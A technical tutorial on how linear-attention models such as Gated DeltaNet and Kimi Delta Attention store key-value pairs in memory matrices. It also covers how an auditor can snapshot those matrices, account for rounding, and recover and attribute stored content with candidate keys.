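# Reading stored key-value associations out of outer-product and delta-rule memory matrices

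## How a memory matrix stores key-value pairs

Linear attention lets a neural network carry information forward through a text in a fixed amount of memory. The standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a separate record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and compares each new token with all of those records, so its memory grows with the text. A linear-attention layer instead has several parallel heads, each of which holds one fixed-size matrix that every new token changes slightly.

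A memory matrix is an associative memory: given one vector, the key, it returns another vector stored with it, the value. All the pairs are stored in the same matrix entries, which makes the memory efficient to run but hard to read from outside. A snapshot, meaning a copy of the matrices saved at one moment, contains the combined result of perhaps thousands of writes, with nothing to mark which write contributed what. How much of the stored content one can recover, and how confidently one can trace its origin, depends first of all on the rule the model used to write it.

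### From a token to a write and a read

Each token enters a layer as a vector x, often thousands of numbers long. The head multiplies x by three matrices that stay fixed after training to produce three shorter vectors: the key k, the address to write to; the value v, the content to write; and the query q, the address to read from. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that in every layer but the first, x already contains information about the surrounding context. The value written at the token "Paris" therefore depends on how the lower layers have processed that token in its sentence, and may differ considerably from a code for the word alone.

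Working models add a few steps. In Gated DeltaNet (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024, *Gated Delta Networks*), the key, query and value vectors pass through a short convolution, which mixes in the tokens just before, and then through a smooth nonlinear function. The head then scales the key and the query to length one. The convolution leaves traces of the preceding tokens in each key, and the unit length makes an exact overwrite possible.

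The simplest write is additive. Let $S_{t-1}$ be the head's memory matrix before token number t and $S_t$ the matrix after it, starting from all zeros:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The term $v_t k_t^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the value times the j-th number of the key. S thus has $d_v$ rows, one for each coordinate of the value, and $d_k$ columns, one for each coordinate of the key. To read, the head multiplies the matrix by the query:

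$$o_t = S_t q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i \,(k_i^\top q_t)$$

The output $o_t$ is a weighted sum of all the values written so far, where each value's weight is the inner product of its key with the query. If the query equals a unit-length key that is orthogonal to all the other keys, the output is that key's value. If the other keys are not orthogonal to it, the output also includes multiples of their values, an effect known as interference.

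Removing the softmax from ordinary attention gives the same memory matrix. Ordinary attention keeps the keys as columns of a growing matrix K and the values as columns of V, and computes V softmax(Kᵀq), where the softmax turns the inner products into positive weights that sum to one. Without the softmax, the output is V(Kᵀq), which equals (VKᵀ)q, and VKᵀ is exactly the sum of outer products above. The head can therefore store this fixed-size matrix instead of the growing list of keys and values, but retrieval becomes less selective. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe the softmax as the component that discriminates sharply among many stored items, and they observe that without it even an endlessly growing list of keys and values is only as powerful as the fixed matrix.

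Early linear transformers also passed keys and queries through a function called a feature map and divided each output by a running total. Later models mostly dropped the division. In models that still use a feature map, k and q in these equations stand for its output vectors.

### Correcting before writing

The additive write never removes anything. Suppose a text says a meeting is at three o'clock and later moves it to four, and the head produces the same key both times. Both values are then stored under that key, and a read returns their sum.

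The delta rule deals with this by reading before it writes:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

Here $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value already stored at the new key, and the bracket is the difference between the token's value and the stored one. The write strength $\beta_t$, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the matrix. The head computes $\beta_t$ from x for each token.

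Reading at the same key right after the update returns the old value plus $\beta_t$ times the squared length of the key times the difference between the new and old values. If the key has length one, the result is $(1-\beta_t)$ times the old value plus $\beta_t$ times the new one. At $\beta_t = 0$ the matrix doesn't change. At $\beta_t = 1$ the new value completely replaces the old one, but only if the key has length one, as Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) specify in *Gated DeltaNet-2*. A key of length two would make the correction four times too large.

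Multiplying out the bracket gives a second form of the same rule:

$$S_t = \beta_t v_t k_t^\top + S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

where I is the identity matrix. The second term shows the side effect. The rule removes the part of the old matrix that lies along $k_t$ (all of it at full strength, a share of it otherwise), and any earlier item whose key partly pointed that way loses something as well.

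Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) interpret the two rules as learning algorithms in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖², so the correction shrinks as the memory's output approaches v. The additive rule descends a loss equal to minus the inner product of Sk and v, which has no minimum, and the rule adds the same amount again even when the memory already returns v perfectly.

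### Forgetting

The delta rule edits one address at a time and has no means of clearing the whole matrix when, say, one document ends and another begins. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the head also computes for each token:

$$S_t = \beta_t v_t k_t^\top + \alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

The head first shrinks the old matrix by $\alpha_t$, then reads the shrunken matrix at $k_t$ and writes back $\beta_t$ times the difference between the new value $v_t$ and that readout. A gate $\alpha_t$ near 1 approximately recovers the plain delta rule, while one near 0 erases most of the old memory. The gates multiply across tokens, so at 0.99 per token, decay alone reduces a stored item to about 37% of its original strength after a hundred tokens.

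To test what the delta rule and decay each contribute, Yang and colleagues compared three models of 1.3 billion parameters: DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule alone; Mamba2, which uses an additive write with decay; and a model that uses the gated delta rule. Each had to return a single item hidden in a long text. In 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, where there is little else to store, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, the gated model 91.8% and Mamba2 only 30.4%, because decay had worn the item away. When the item was a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of real essays, the gated model scored 92.2%, Mamba2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%, because DeltaNet had no way to clear out irrelevant content. At 8,000 tokens of essays, even the gated model fell to 29.6%. These scores measure what a whole model can use, not what someone could extract by carefully examining its matrices, but they suggest that much of what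 a model writes is no longer stored cleanly by the end of a long text.

Newer designs loosen the rule further. In Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), as Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, write it, the single gate becomes a row of gates, one for each column of S, so the head can keep some key channels and let others fade:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}D_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

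with the gates on the diagonal of the matrix $D_t$. If all the gates are equal, Gated DeltaNet comes back.

Gated DeltaNet-2 also splits the write strength in two, one set of gates for erasing and another for writing. Writing $\bar S$ for the decayed matrix $S_{t-1}D_t$, its update, converted from the transposed form that Hatamizadeh and colleagues use, is

$$S_t = \bar S + \big(w_t \odot v_t - \bar S\,(b_t \odot k_t)\big)\,k_t^\top$$

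where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $b_t$ holds the erase gates and $w_t$ the write gates. If a write gate is zero, that coordinate of the value never enters the matrix, and no later reading can bring it back.

RWKV-7, a recurrent language model from the same period as Gated DeltaNet, replaces the bracketed factor with $\mathrm{diag}(d_t) - a_t b_t^\top$, where the model computes the vectors $d_t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ for each token. The direction it erases can therefore differ from the key it writes to.

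### A two-item example

An example with two pairs in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose the first token writes the value v₁ = (1, 0) at the key k₁ = (1, 0), and the second writes v₂ = (0, 1) at k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one (for k₂, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1). Their inner product is 0.6, so they overlap considerably.

The additive rule forms the two outer products and adds them:

$$v_1k_1^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_2k_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_{\text{add}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

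The order of the two writes makes no difference to the sum.

Under the delta rule with β = 1 and no decay, the first write meets an empty matrix, so there is nothing to correct and the result is $v_1k_1^\top$ as before. The second write begins with a read at k₂:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Nobody has written at k₂ yet, but the overlap with k₁ makes the memory return 0.6 of v₁ there. The rule treats this as an old value in need of removal. The difference is (0, 1) − (0.6, 0) = (−0.6, 1), and the head writes that vector, the pseudo-value, in place of v₂:

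$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.36&-0.48\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding this to the matrix from the first write gives

$$S_{\text{delta}} = \begin{pmatrix}1-0.36&0-0.48\\0+0.6&0+0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The two final matrices have the same bottom rows but different top rows. The second token causes the entire difference, even though its value has a zero in the top coordinate.

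A decay gate of 0.9 at the second step changes the top row to (0.576, −0.432), nine tenths of its value without the gate, and leaves the bottom row unchanged. This is the result for Gated DeltaNet, which decays the old matrix before reading from it. Irie and Gershman also list a variant that reads from the old matrix before decay and applies the gate only in the sum, which gives a top row of (0.54, −0.48). The two formulas look almost the same, so anyone recomputing a model's writes has to check its code for where the gate acts.

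### Where the idea comes from

The write and read operations are much older than transformers. In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen described the correlation matrix memory, which stores associations as outer products and retrieves them with a matrix-vector product. Karl Steinbuch had built related schemes in the early 1960s. In those systems, the designer fixed the rule and supplied the patterns to associate.

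In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced fast weight programmers, in which a network learns to produce the patterns to be stored. This "slow" network, whose weights change only during training, produces pairs of vectors at every step. The outer product of each pair changes the weights of a second, "fast" network while it runs, and these fast weights serve as short-term memory.

Linear transformers appeared in 2020 as a way to reduce the computation that attention requires. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues showed that they were equivalent to the older fast weight programmers, apart from the division by a running total. Viewing linear transformers this way exposed two weaknesses. A matrix with $d_k$ columns can hold at most $d_k$ mutually orthogonal keys, and a purely additive memory cannot revise what it holds. To address the second weakness, they used the delta rule, an error-correcting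 procedure that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published in 1960, and let the network set the write strength.

Their training procedure processed each text one token at a time, which was too slow for large models. Yang, Wang and colleagues sped up training in 2024 with an algorithm that processes tokens in blocks, and used it to train a delta-rule model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet followed within the year.

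### Models that use memory matrices

Several of the largest open-weight models now contain delta-rule matrices. Anyone can run these models and save their internal state, because their developers publish the weights. Nearly all of them are hybrids that keep some ordinary attention layers. The counts below come from two pages by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. *Hybrid attention* covers Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, and *LLM Architecture Gallery*, as it stood in late November 2026, covers the newer models.

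| Model | Layers with memory matrices | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 |
| GLM refresh of August 2026 | 34 KDA | 11 |
| 72-layer extension of Ling 3.0 Flash | 63 KDA | 9 |

Kimi K3 is by far the biggest of these. On its product site, Kimi (2026), the developer Moonshot AI calls it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Solar Open 2, from the Korean company Upstage, follows the same pattern of three KDA layers to one attention layer. RWKV-7, by contrast, has no attention layers.

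Other hybrids use the additive write with decay, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, which have Mamba-2 recurrent layers. Many current open models have no recurrent memory. For example, Tencent's Hy4, released in November 2026, uses 78 layers of sparse attention instead.

Raschka explains that hybrids include attention layers because a recurrent layer has to compress the past, while an attention layer can go back to individual tokens in its cache. A name or number from the text may therefore be available to the model through the cache even if no memory matrix holds a readable trace of it, so a failed search of the matrices is weak evidence that the model has lost the item.

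### Recovery and attribution

An auditor with a snapshot of the matrix usually wants both recovery, which means obtaining a value that the matrix holds, and attribution, which means identifying the token whose write put it there. Recovering a value does not automatically identify that token.

Suppose a head writes by the delta rule with β = 1 and no decay. A text produces the same unit key and the same value at positions 40 and 900, and every other key is orthogonal to that one. The first write stores the value. At the second, the difference between the new value and the stored one is zero, so nothing is added. Reading at the key recovers the value perfectly, but the matrix would be identical if either of the two tokens had been missing, so no analysis of the matrix alone can determine which token the value came from.

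The additive matrix in the example has a similar problem. Writing (1, 0.6) at key (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) at key (0, 1) produces exactly the same matrix as the two writes described above, even though the values and the second key are different.

Attribution can also succeed where recovery fails. Suppose the auditor logged every key and value as the model ran, so the log shows which token wrote at a certain key, and the decay gate then stayed at 0.9 for the next two hundred tokens. Less than a billionth of the write remains in the matrix, far too little to distinguish from rounding error and later writes. Even without decay, a token can add a different value from the one it brought, as the second token in the example did when it brought (0, 1) and added (−0.6, 1). The matrix doesn't store token positions, so identifying a source always requires a record from outside it.

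## Taking a snapshot and the records needed to read it

The auditor first chooses when to copy the memory matrices. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in blocks, and the software normally keeps only the final matrices. During decode, the model generates one token at a time and updates every matrix after each token. To capture the matrices after a particular token inside a prompt, the auditor has to end the prompt there or feed in the tokens one at a time.

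An auditor can learn much more from two consecutive snapshots than from one. In Gated DeltaNet, subtracting the decayed earlier matrix from the later one isolates the last write: $S_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} = u_t k_t^\top$, where $u_t$ is the pseudo-value. In the two-item example, where nothing decays, the difference has rows (−0.36, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8). Both are multiples of the second key, so the auditor can recover that key except for its sign.

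Saving every layer and head is simplest, but researchers often save fewer. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) ran 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens through Qwen3.5-0.8B and used the matrices from all 16 heads in each of layers 1, 9 and 17. Young then concentrated on one head in layer 9 because it showed the effect under study most clearly. An auditor who does this should keep the matrices from the other heads, so that someone can later check whether the chosen head is typical.

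### How large the files are

One 128-by-128 head matrix holds 16,384 numbers, which take 64 KiB at four bytes each (32-bit floating point, or FP32). A Qwen3-Next layer has 32 such matrices. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives their combined size as 2 MB, so the model's 36 recurrent layers need about 72 MB. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 48 layers of 48 heads for Qwen3.8-27B, or 2,304 matrices and 144 MiB. Kimi Linear has 20 layers of 32 heads and needs 40 MiB. These sizes do not depend on how many tokens the model has processed.

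Saving the matrices of Qwen3.8-27B after every token would take 144 GiB for 1,024 tokens. A log of the keys and values for the same tokens takes at most 2.25 GiB, and less if heads share keys, as in Qwen3-Next, where each key head serves two value heads. The sizes below are for Qwen3.8-27B. They assume every number is in FP32, except for the convolution buffer and the attention cache, where they are the sizes Yao and colleagues give for a running server.

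| What to save | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| All memory matrices | 144 MiB per snapshot | Reading the memory |
| Buffer of the short convolution | 2.8 MiB per snapshot | Computing the next token's key; resuming the model |
| Attention cache | 64 KiB per token of text | Resuming the model |
| Keys and values, as they enter the write | Up to 2.25 MiB per token | Querying and attribution |
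| Decay gates and write strengths | 18 KiB per token | Working out how much of each write survives |
| Token identifiers, in order | 4 bytes per token | Naming the source of a write |
| Each head's query and output at the last token | Up to 2.25 MiB, once | Testing the copy |

The convolution buffer, which is easy to forget, holds the data the layer needs from the last few tokens. If the snapshot omits it, the first keys computed afterward are wrong.

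Running the model on a server complicates the snapshot. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, can reserve five state slots for each request in the configuration that Yao and colleagues describe. It can also divide the heads among several processors. The auditor has to find the slot that belongs to the chosen token and put the heads back in order. The auditor should also record the exact model weights and software version in the same file.

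### Why the matrix alone has no readable addresses

The columns of a DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet memory matrix don't reveal anything about the stored keys, even though each column corresponds to one coordinate of the key. This follows from a result that Nazari and Rusch (2026) prove in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*. Replacing every key k with Tk and every query q with Tq, where T is any rotation or reflection ($T^\top T = I$), makes the head build a different matrix, S′, but produce exactly the same outputs.

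The proof takes two lines. Suppose that $S'_{t-1} = S_{t-1}T^\top$, which is true at the start because both matrices are zero. Then

$$S'_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}T^\top(I - \beta_t\, T k_t k_t^\top T^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top T^\top = S_t T^\top$$

$$S'_t\,(Tq_t) = S_t T^\top T q_t = S_t q_t$$

The first line shows that the relation carries over to the next token, and the second that the outputs agree.

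A quarter turn of the two-item example shows what can go wrong. It moves the second key from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6) and changes the delta-rule matrix as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.64\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Reading the new matrix at the turned key returns the correct value, (0, 1). But an auditor who reads it at the old key, (0.6, 0.8), gets (0.8, 0). This looks like a strong, clean trace of the other token's value, and the auditor can't tell from the matrix alone that it is wrong.

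The proof requires the decay gate to be a single number. In KDA, a general rotation mixes channels that decay at different rates, so a KDA head does have preferred axes. But you can't work out from those axes which keys the text produced.

The short convolutions also tie Gated DeltaNet to particular axes. Nazari and Rusch point out that the convolution has a separate filter for each channel, so rotating the channels beforehand would mix numbers meant for different filters. SiLU, the smooth nonlinear function applied next, has the same problem because it acts on one coordinate at a time. The proof therefore covers the memory operation but not the whole layer.

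Nazari and Rusch rotated the key channels of a 370-million-parameter DeltaNet onto their principal components (the directions along which the keys vary most), adjusted the filters to match as closely as single-channel filters allow, and kept the more variable half. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 30 to 320,000, no better than when they kept the less variable half. In a model trained with one filter shared by all the channels of a head, the same procedure raised perplexity only to 156. A trained layer therefore has definite coordinates, set by its weights and filters. An auditor has to recompute keys with those exact weights, because keys from another training run of the same design would be in different coordinates.

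### What each level of access allows

With the matrix alone, one can measure its overall size, estimate how many directions it uses, and check whether two snapshots of the same head differ. These measurements don't require knowing the keys, because rotating the keys leaves the singular values unchanged. One cannot recover the stored keys or the number of writes from the matrix alone, because many different sets of key-value pairs add up to the same matrix.

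With the model's weights as well, an auditor can compute keys for any text and follow a readout through the layer's output projection to see how it affects the model's predictions. But without a record of the text the model read, the auditor doesn't know which keys to compute. This is less serious in the first layer, where a key depends only on its token and the few tokens before it, so the auditor can compute keys for the whole vocabulary in some common contexts. In higher layers, a key depends on all the earlier text, which has far too many possibilities to enumerate.

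Candidate texts make the search practical. The auditor runs each candidate through the model, collects its keys and tries them on the snapshot. If a candidate is the complete original text, the auditor can use a stronger test, since running that text again should rebuild the entire matrix up to small numerical differences. A candidate with the right sentence but the wrong opening gives keys that are only approximately right.

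With a full log of every key, value, gate and write strength in order, the auditor doesn't have to guess the addresses and can replay the writes to work out each token's share of the final matrix. The log should come from the same run as the snapshot, because a second run on different hardware or software may round differently.

### Errors in copying and recomputing

Transposing the matrix is probably the easiest mistake to make. Nazari and Rusch write it with values along the rows and keys along the columns, while Yao and colleagues, Young, and Gupta and colleagues do the opposite. If the matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns, the software raises no error when it is transposed. In the example, reading the transposed matrix at the second key gives about (0.86, 0.35) instead of the correct (0, 1).

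Without scaling to length one, a key of length two returns a readout twice as large as a key of length one would, so the longest keys appear to be the best matches in a comparison of many candidates. Scaling before SiLU instead of after it also changes the key's direction. The readout itself may be scaled too. Gupta and colleagues divide it by the square root of the head dimension, which makes every output about 11 times smaller when that dimension is 128. The readout keeps its direction, but its size can no longer be compared with that of the original value.

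Published equations for the Gated DeltaNet update also differ in where they apply the decay gate. Gupta and colleagues read the old matrix before decay, and Yao and colleagues read it after, so the only way to tell which order a model used is to check the code that ran.

For older linear transformers, the auditor also needs two records, the feature map and the sum of all the mapped keys. If the model passes keys through a feature map, the matrix's columns correspond to the map's outputs, so the auditor has to read with mapped keys, not raw ones. If the model also divides by a running total, the auditor has to save the sum to compute the divisor. For the additive matrix in the example, treating the keys as already mapped, the sum is (1.6, 0.8). Reading at the first key gives (1, 0.6). The inner product of that key with the sum is 1.6, and dividing by it gives the model's actual output, (0.625,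 0.375).

Some software updates the state in place, overwriting the old numbers in memory. Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers work this way, so Young had to make a full copy of the cache for every experimental condition. If the auditor's program stores only a reference to the matrix, its "before" and "after" snapshots will both contain the latest state, and their difference will be zero. Trying several candidate texts from one uncopied snapshot is worse, because each trial adds its own writes to the state the next trial starts from, and this contamination is harder to notice.

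Recomputing the head's output for the last token detects most of these errors. The saved matrix multiplied by that token's saved query, with whatever scale or division the model uses, should almost exactly match the head's saved output from before any later normalisation.

### When and where rounding matters

Saving the numbers in the server's own format is safest. SGLang stores these matrices in FP32 by default, but holding them for many users at once takes a lot of memory, so developers have begun to compress them. The usual method, quantisation, stores each number as a small integer times a shared scale. Yao and colleagues tested models whose software compressed the matrices again after every generated token. The scores are average percentages over seven reasoning, coding and instruction-following benchmarks.

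| Format of the state | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 80.60 | 61.52 |
| 8-bit, uniform | 71.86 | 56.02 |
| 6-bit, uniform | 45.04 | 45.70 |
| 4-bit, uniform | 12.73 | 21.63 |
| STEPQuant, about 6 bits | 80.59 | 61.47 |
| STEPQuant, about 4 bits | 80.51 | 58.52 |

Some models are much more fragile. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 70.16% to 36.49% with uniform 8-bit states.

These losses come from rounding over and over. Let $E_t$ be the accumulated error in the matrix after token t and $\varepsilon_t$ the new rounding error. In the orientation used here, Yao and colleagues' result is

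$$E_t = E_{t-1}D_t\,(I - \beta_t k_tk_t^\top) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $D_t$ holds the decay gates. Old error fades with the gates, and each write also removes some of the error that lies along its key. If keys have length at most one, and gates and write strengths are between 0 and 1, the update never amplifies an existing error. The trouble is that every step adds another.

The delta rule contributes much of the repair. Yao and colleagues introduced a single rounding error into 32 Qwen heads and followed it through 7,936 further updates. They then repeated the run with an artificial update that computed its corrections from the error-free matrix, so its corrections did not depend on the error. This made the total squared error in the outputs about 27 times larger for a 6-bit error and 19 times larger for an 8-bit one.

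This repair cannot keep up with repeated rounding. When the server compressed Qwen's state to 6 bits after a 2,048-token prompt and again at every step after that, the model's prediction loss was 0.10 nats per token above normal over the first 256 tokens. After about 6,000 tokens the excess had grown to 2.10 nats, so the model typically gave the correct next token about an eighth of its normal probability. If the server compresses its states, a snapshot from the end of the prompt is therefore much safer than one from late in a long answer.

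Rounding error accumulates most in heads that forget slowly. Across all 2,304 Qwen heads, a head's half-life, the time its gates take to halve an old item, correlated at 0.80 with its accumulated 6-bit error, and the quarter of heads with the longest half-lives accounted for 52.5% of the total error. This is a problem for auditors because these heads are the most likely to hold something from early in the text. Rounding can also stop an item from fading when it should. With 6-bit integers, which run from −31 to 31, a gate of 0.99 turns a stored 20 into 19.8, which rounds back to 20. As long as newer writes keep the scale steady, the item never decays, and a reader will overestimate how much of it the model should still have.

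The precision needed also depends on location within the matrix. In a typical Qwen matrix, the largest key column is 10.3 times the size of the median column, and the largest value row is 19.4 times the size of the median row. A single scale wide enough for the large entries leaves few levels for the small ones. Errors of equal size produced 117 times as much squared error in the next output when they were in the most influential eighth of key channels as when they were in the least influential eighth. STEPQuant uses these differences, giving rows and columns separate scales and long-lived heads more bits. But it ranks channels by the model's own queries, and an auditor's candidate keys may depend on channels that the model rarely reads.

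High benchmark scores with a compressed state therefore don't guarantee that faint items can still be read. With 6 bits and one scale per key channel, any entry smaller than about 1.6% of the largest in its channel becomes zero. Rounding can also disturb the cancellation that delta-rule memories rely on. In the example, the top entry of the readout at the second key is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, but rounding the matrix to 4 bits with a single scale changes it to 0.046, a small trace of the first value that is absent from the exact readout. If the server compresses its states, the auditor should save the integers and scales along with the decoded matrix, because they are needed to work out how large a readout must be before rounding can be ruled out as its source.

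## Querying the matrix with candidate keys

Once the copied matrix reproduces the head's own output, the auditor collects candidate keys, multiplies the matrix by each one, and turns the resulting vectors into tokens. The auditor then compares the scores with those from keys unrelated to the text. This comparison is necessary because the matrix returns a vector for almost any key, whether or not the model stored anything under it.

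### Building a key bank

No table lists one key for every word in the vocabulary, because a word's key depends on the layer, the head and the context. "Paris" has at least as many keys as the model has key heads, and its key after "moved to" differs from its key after "Treaty of".

An auditor has to get candidate keys by running the model on candidate texts. To check whether a text mentioned a certain person, for example, the auditor collects a few dozen sentences that mention the person in plausible ways, runs the model on them and saves the key at each mention. If the name has several tokens, the last one is a sensible place to start, because the model has processed the whole name by then.

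The saved key must be the vector used in the write, after the convolution, SiLU and scaling. According to *Dual DeltaNet* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026), values in a KDA layer go through the same steps except the scaling, so their lengths can differ.

Each key in the bank needs a label giving its layer, head, token, position and source text. The auditor should also save the value and the write strength from the same position, since the value helps with decoding later. If the write strength is close to zero, the model hardly writes at that token, so a failed search for its key means little. Where two value heads share one key head, as in Qwen3-Next, the same keys work for both matrices.

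Before using the bank, the auditor should check how much the keys for the same name vary between sentences. If the keys for one name in fifty sentences are much closer to each other than to the keys for other names, the auditor has a good chance of using the bank to find that name in a sentence the bank doesn't contain. If the keys for different names overlap, only the original text or something very close to it will give a usable key.

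### Keys or the model's own queries

The auditor can also read the matrix with the model's queries. Keys are the natural choice for recovering stored content because they are the addresses the model wrote to. A delta-rule model itself reads the matrix at the key it is about to write to. The auditor learns more about what the model can use by reading with queries, because the head's output is always a readout at a query.

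Probing with a key and probing with a query can give very different results. In *Q-Delta*, Park, Kim and Park (2026) compared the readouts from the same matrix at a token's key and at its query. Over 10,000 steps in three layers of a 340-million-parameter model, the average cosine between the two readouts was about 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. Their model uses a modified delta rule that corrects for both readouts, so the figure may differ in other models. The low cosine doesn't mean that either probe is wrong, because a token often needs to retrieve something other than what it stores.

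Some evidence suggests that good read directions are hard to find without using the model's own read vectors. *DART* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a second way of reading stored states to Mamba-2, which uses additive writes and decay. When the second reader reused the model's read vector, small models recalled between 96% and 100% of the pairs they had to memorise. When it had to learn a separate read vector, recall was 0% in all nine settings. This was a failure of training, so it doesn't prove that a probe from outside the model would fail on a finished matrix, but it is a reason to take probes from the model instead of inventing them.

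To collect queries, the auditor resumes the model from a copy of the full snapshot, including the convolution buffer and the attention cache, and asks it about the candidate item. The auditor then applies the queries from that run to the original matrix, which the question has not altered. For recovery, it makes sense to search with keys first, then use queries to check whether the model can retrieve the associations found with keys.

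### The direct readout

The simplest readout multiplies the matrix by one candidate key. For an additive matrix without decay and with keys of length one, the result is

$$Sk_i = v_i + \sum_{j\neq i} v_j\,(k_j^\top k_i)$$

The first term is the value the auditor wants, and the sum is interference, whose size is the subject of the next section. In the two-item example,

$$S_{\text{add}}k_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

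Reading at the first key gives (1, 0.6) instead of the correct value, (1, 0). The extra 0.6 comes from the second item because the two keys have an inner product of 0.6. Reading at the second key gives (0.6, 1), where the 0.6 comes from the first item for the same reason.

The delta-rule matrix from the example returns exactly (0, 1) at the second key, because the write at that key was the most recent and had full strength. At the first key it returns (0.64, 0.6), because the second write removed part of the first value and added part of its own.

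The direct readout for one candidate key doesn't depend on the other keys in the bank, so the auditor can try a hundred thousand keys, nearly all of them wrong, without affecting the readout at the right one. This makes direct readout the better tool for a first search.

### The joint readout

If the auditor knows all the keys, it is possible to remove the interference. Let K be the matrix with the keys as its columns and V the matrix with the corresponding values. An additive matrix is then $S = VK^\top$, and reading it at all the keys at once gives

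$$SK = VK^\top K = VG$$

where G is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the keys. Each direct readout is therefore a mixture of the stored values, and G contains the proportions. Multiplying by the inverse of G undoes the mixing:

$$SKG^{-1} = V$$

In the example, the two direct readouts form the columns of SK, and the calculation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

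so the joint readout returns (1, 0) at the first key and (0, 1) at the second, exactly as written. (SK and G are equal here only because the example's values happen to be the coordinate axes.)

Geometrically, the columns of $KG^{-1}$ are new probes, one for each item. In the example they are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The first has an inner product of 1 with $k_1$ and 0 with $k_2$, so multiplying S by it gives the first value with no contribution from the second.

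Paul Smolensky called such probes unbinding vectors. His 1990 paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, represents a structure such as a sentence by taking the outer product of each part's vector with the vector for its role, for instance "agent" or "first letter", and summing the results. This is an additive memory with roles as keys. Smolensky proved that if the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the unbinding vectors recover every part exactly. He also showed that the simpler direct readout, which probes with the role vector itself, is exact (up to a scale factor) only if the roles are orthogonal.

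Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) used the same algebra to build a better memory, replacing the sum of outer products with the matrix $VK^{+}$, where $K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$. When the keys are independent, $K^{+}$ equals $G^{-1}K^\top$, and an ordinary read returns each stored value without interference. Otherwise, the read returns the least-squares approximation. They made the correction when storing the items, whereas the auditor makes it when reading a matrix that someone else has filled.

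The delta rule already makes part of Kohonen's correction during writing. Applying $G^{-1}$ to a delta-rule matrix therefore overcorrects and returns pseudo-values, such as (−0.6, 1) for the second token in the example.

### Keys that are nearly dependent

The joint readout becomes unstable when two candidate keys are very similar, because it relies on the small difference between them. For two unit keys with an inner product of 0.6, each unbinding vector has length 1.25. With an inner product of 0.99, the length is about 7.1, so rounding errors and the remains of other items can be about seven times larger than in a direct readout.

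Adding a small positive number λ to the diagonal of G, known as a ridge term, limits this:

$$W = SK\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of W are the estimated values. They minimise the squared error in rebuilding S plus λ times the squared size of W, so large values appear only when they reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty. For the two keys with an inner product of 0.99, setting λ to 0.01 halves the length of the probes, to about 3.6, but each estimate then contains about 75% of its own value and 25% of the other. In the main example, λ = 0.1 gives (0.87, 0.07) at the first key instead of (1, 0). As λ grows, the result approaches a scaled-down direct readout, so λ sets the compromise between the two methods.

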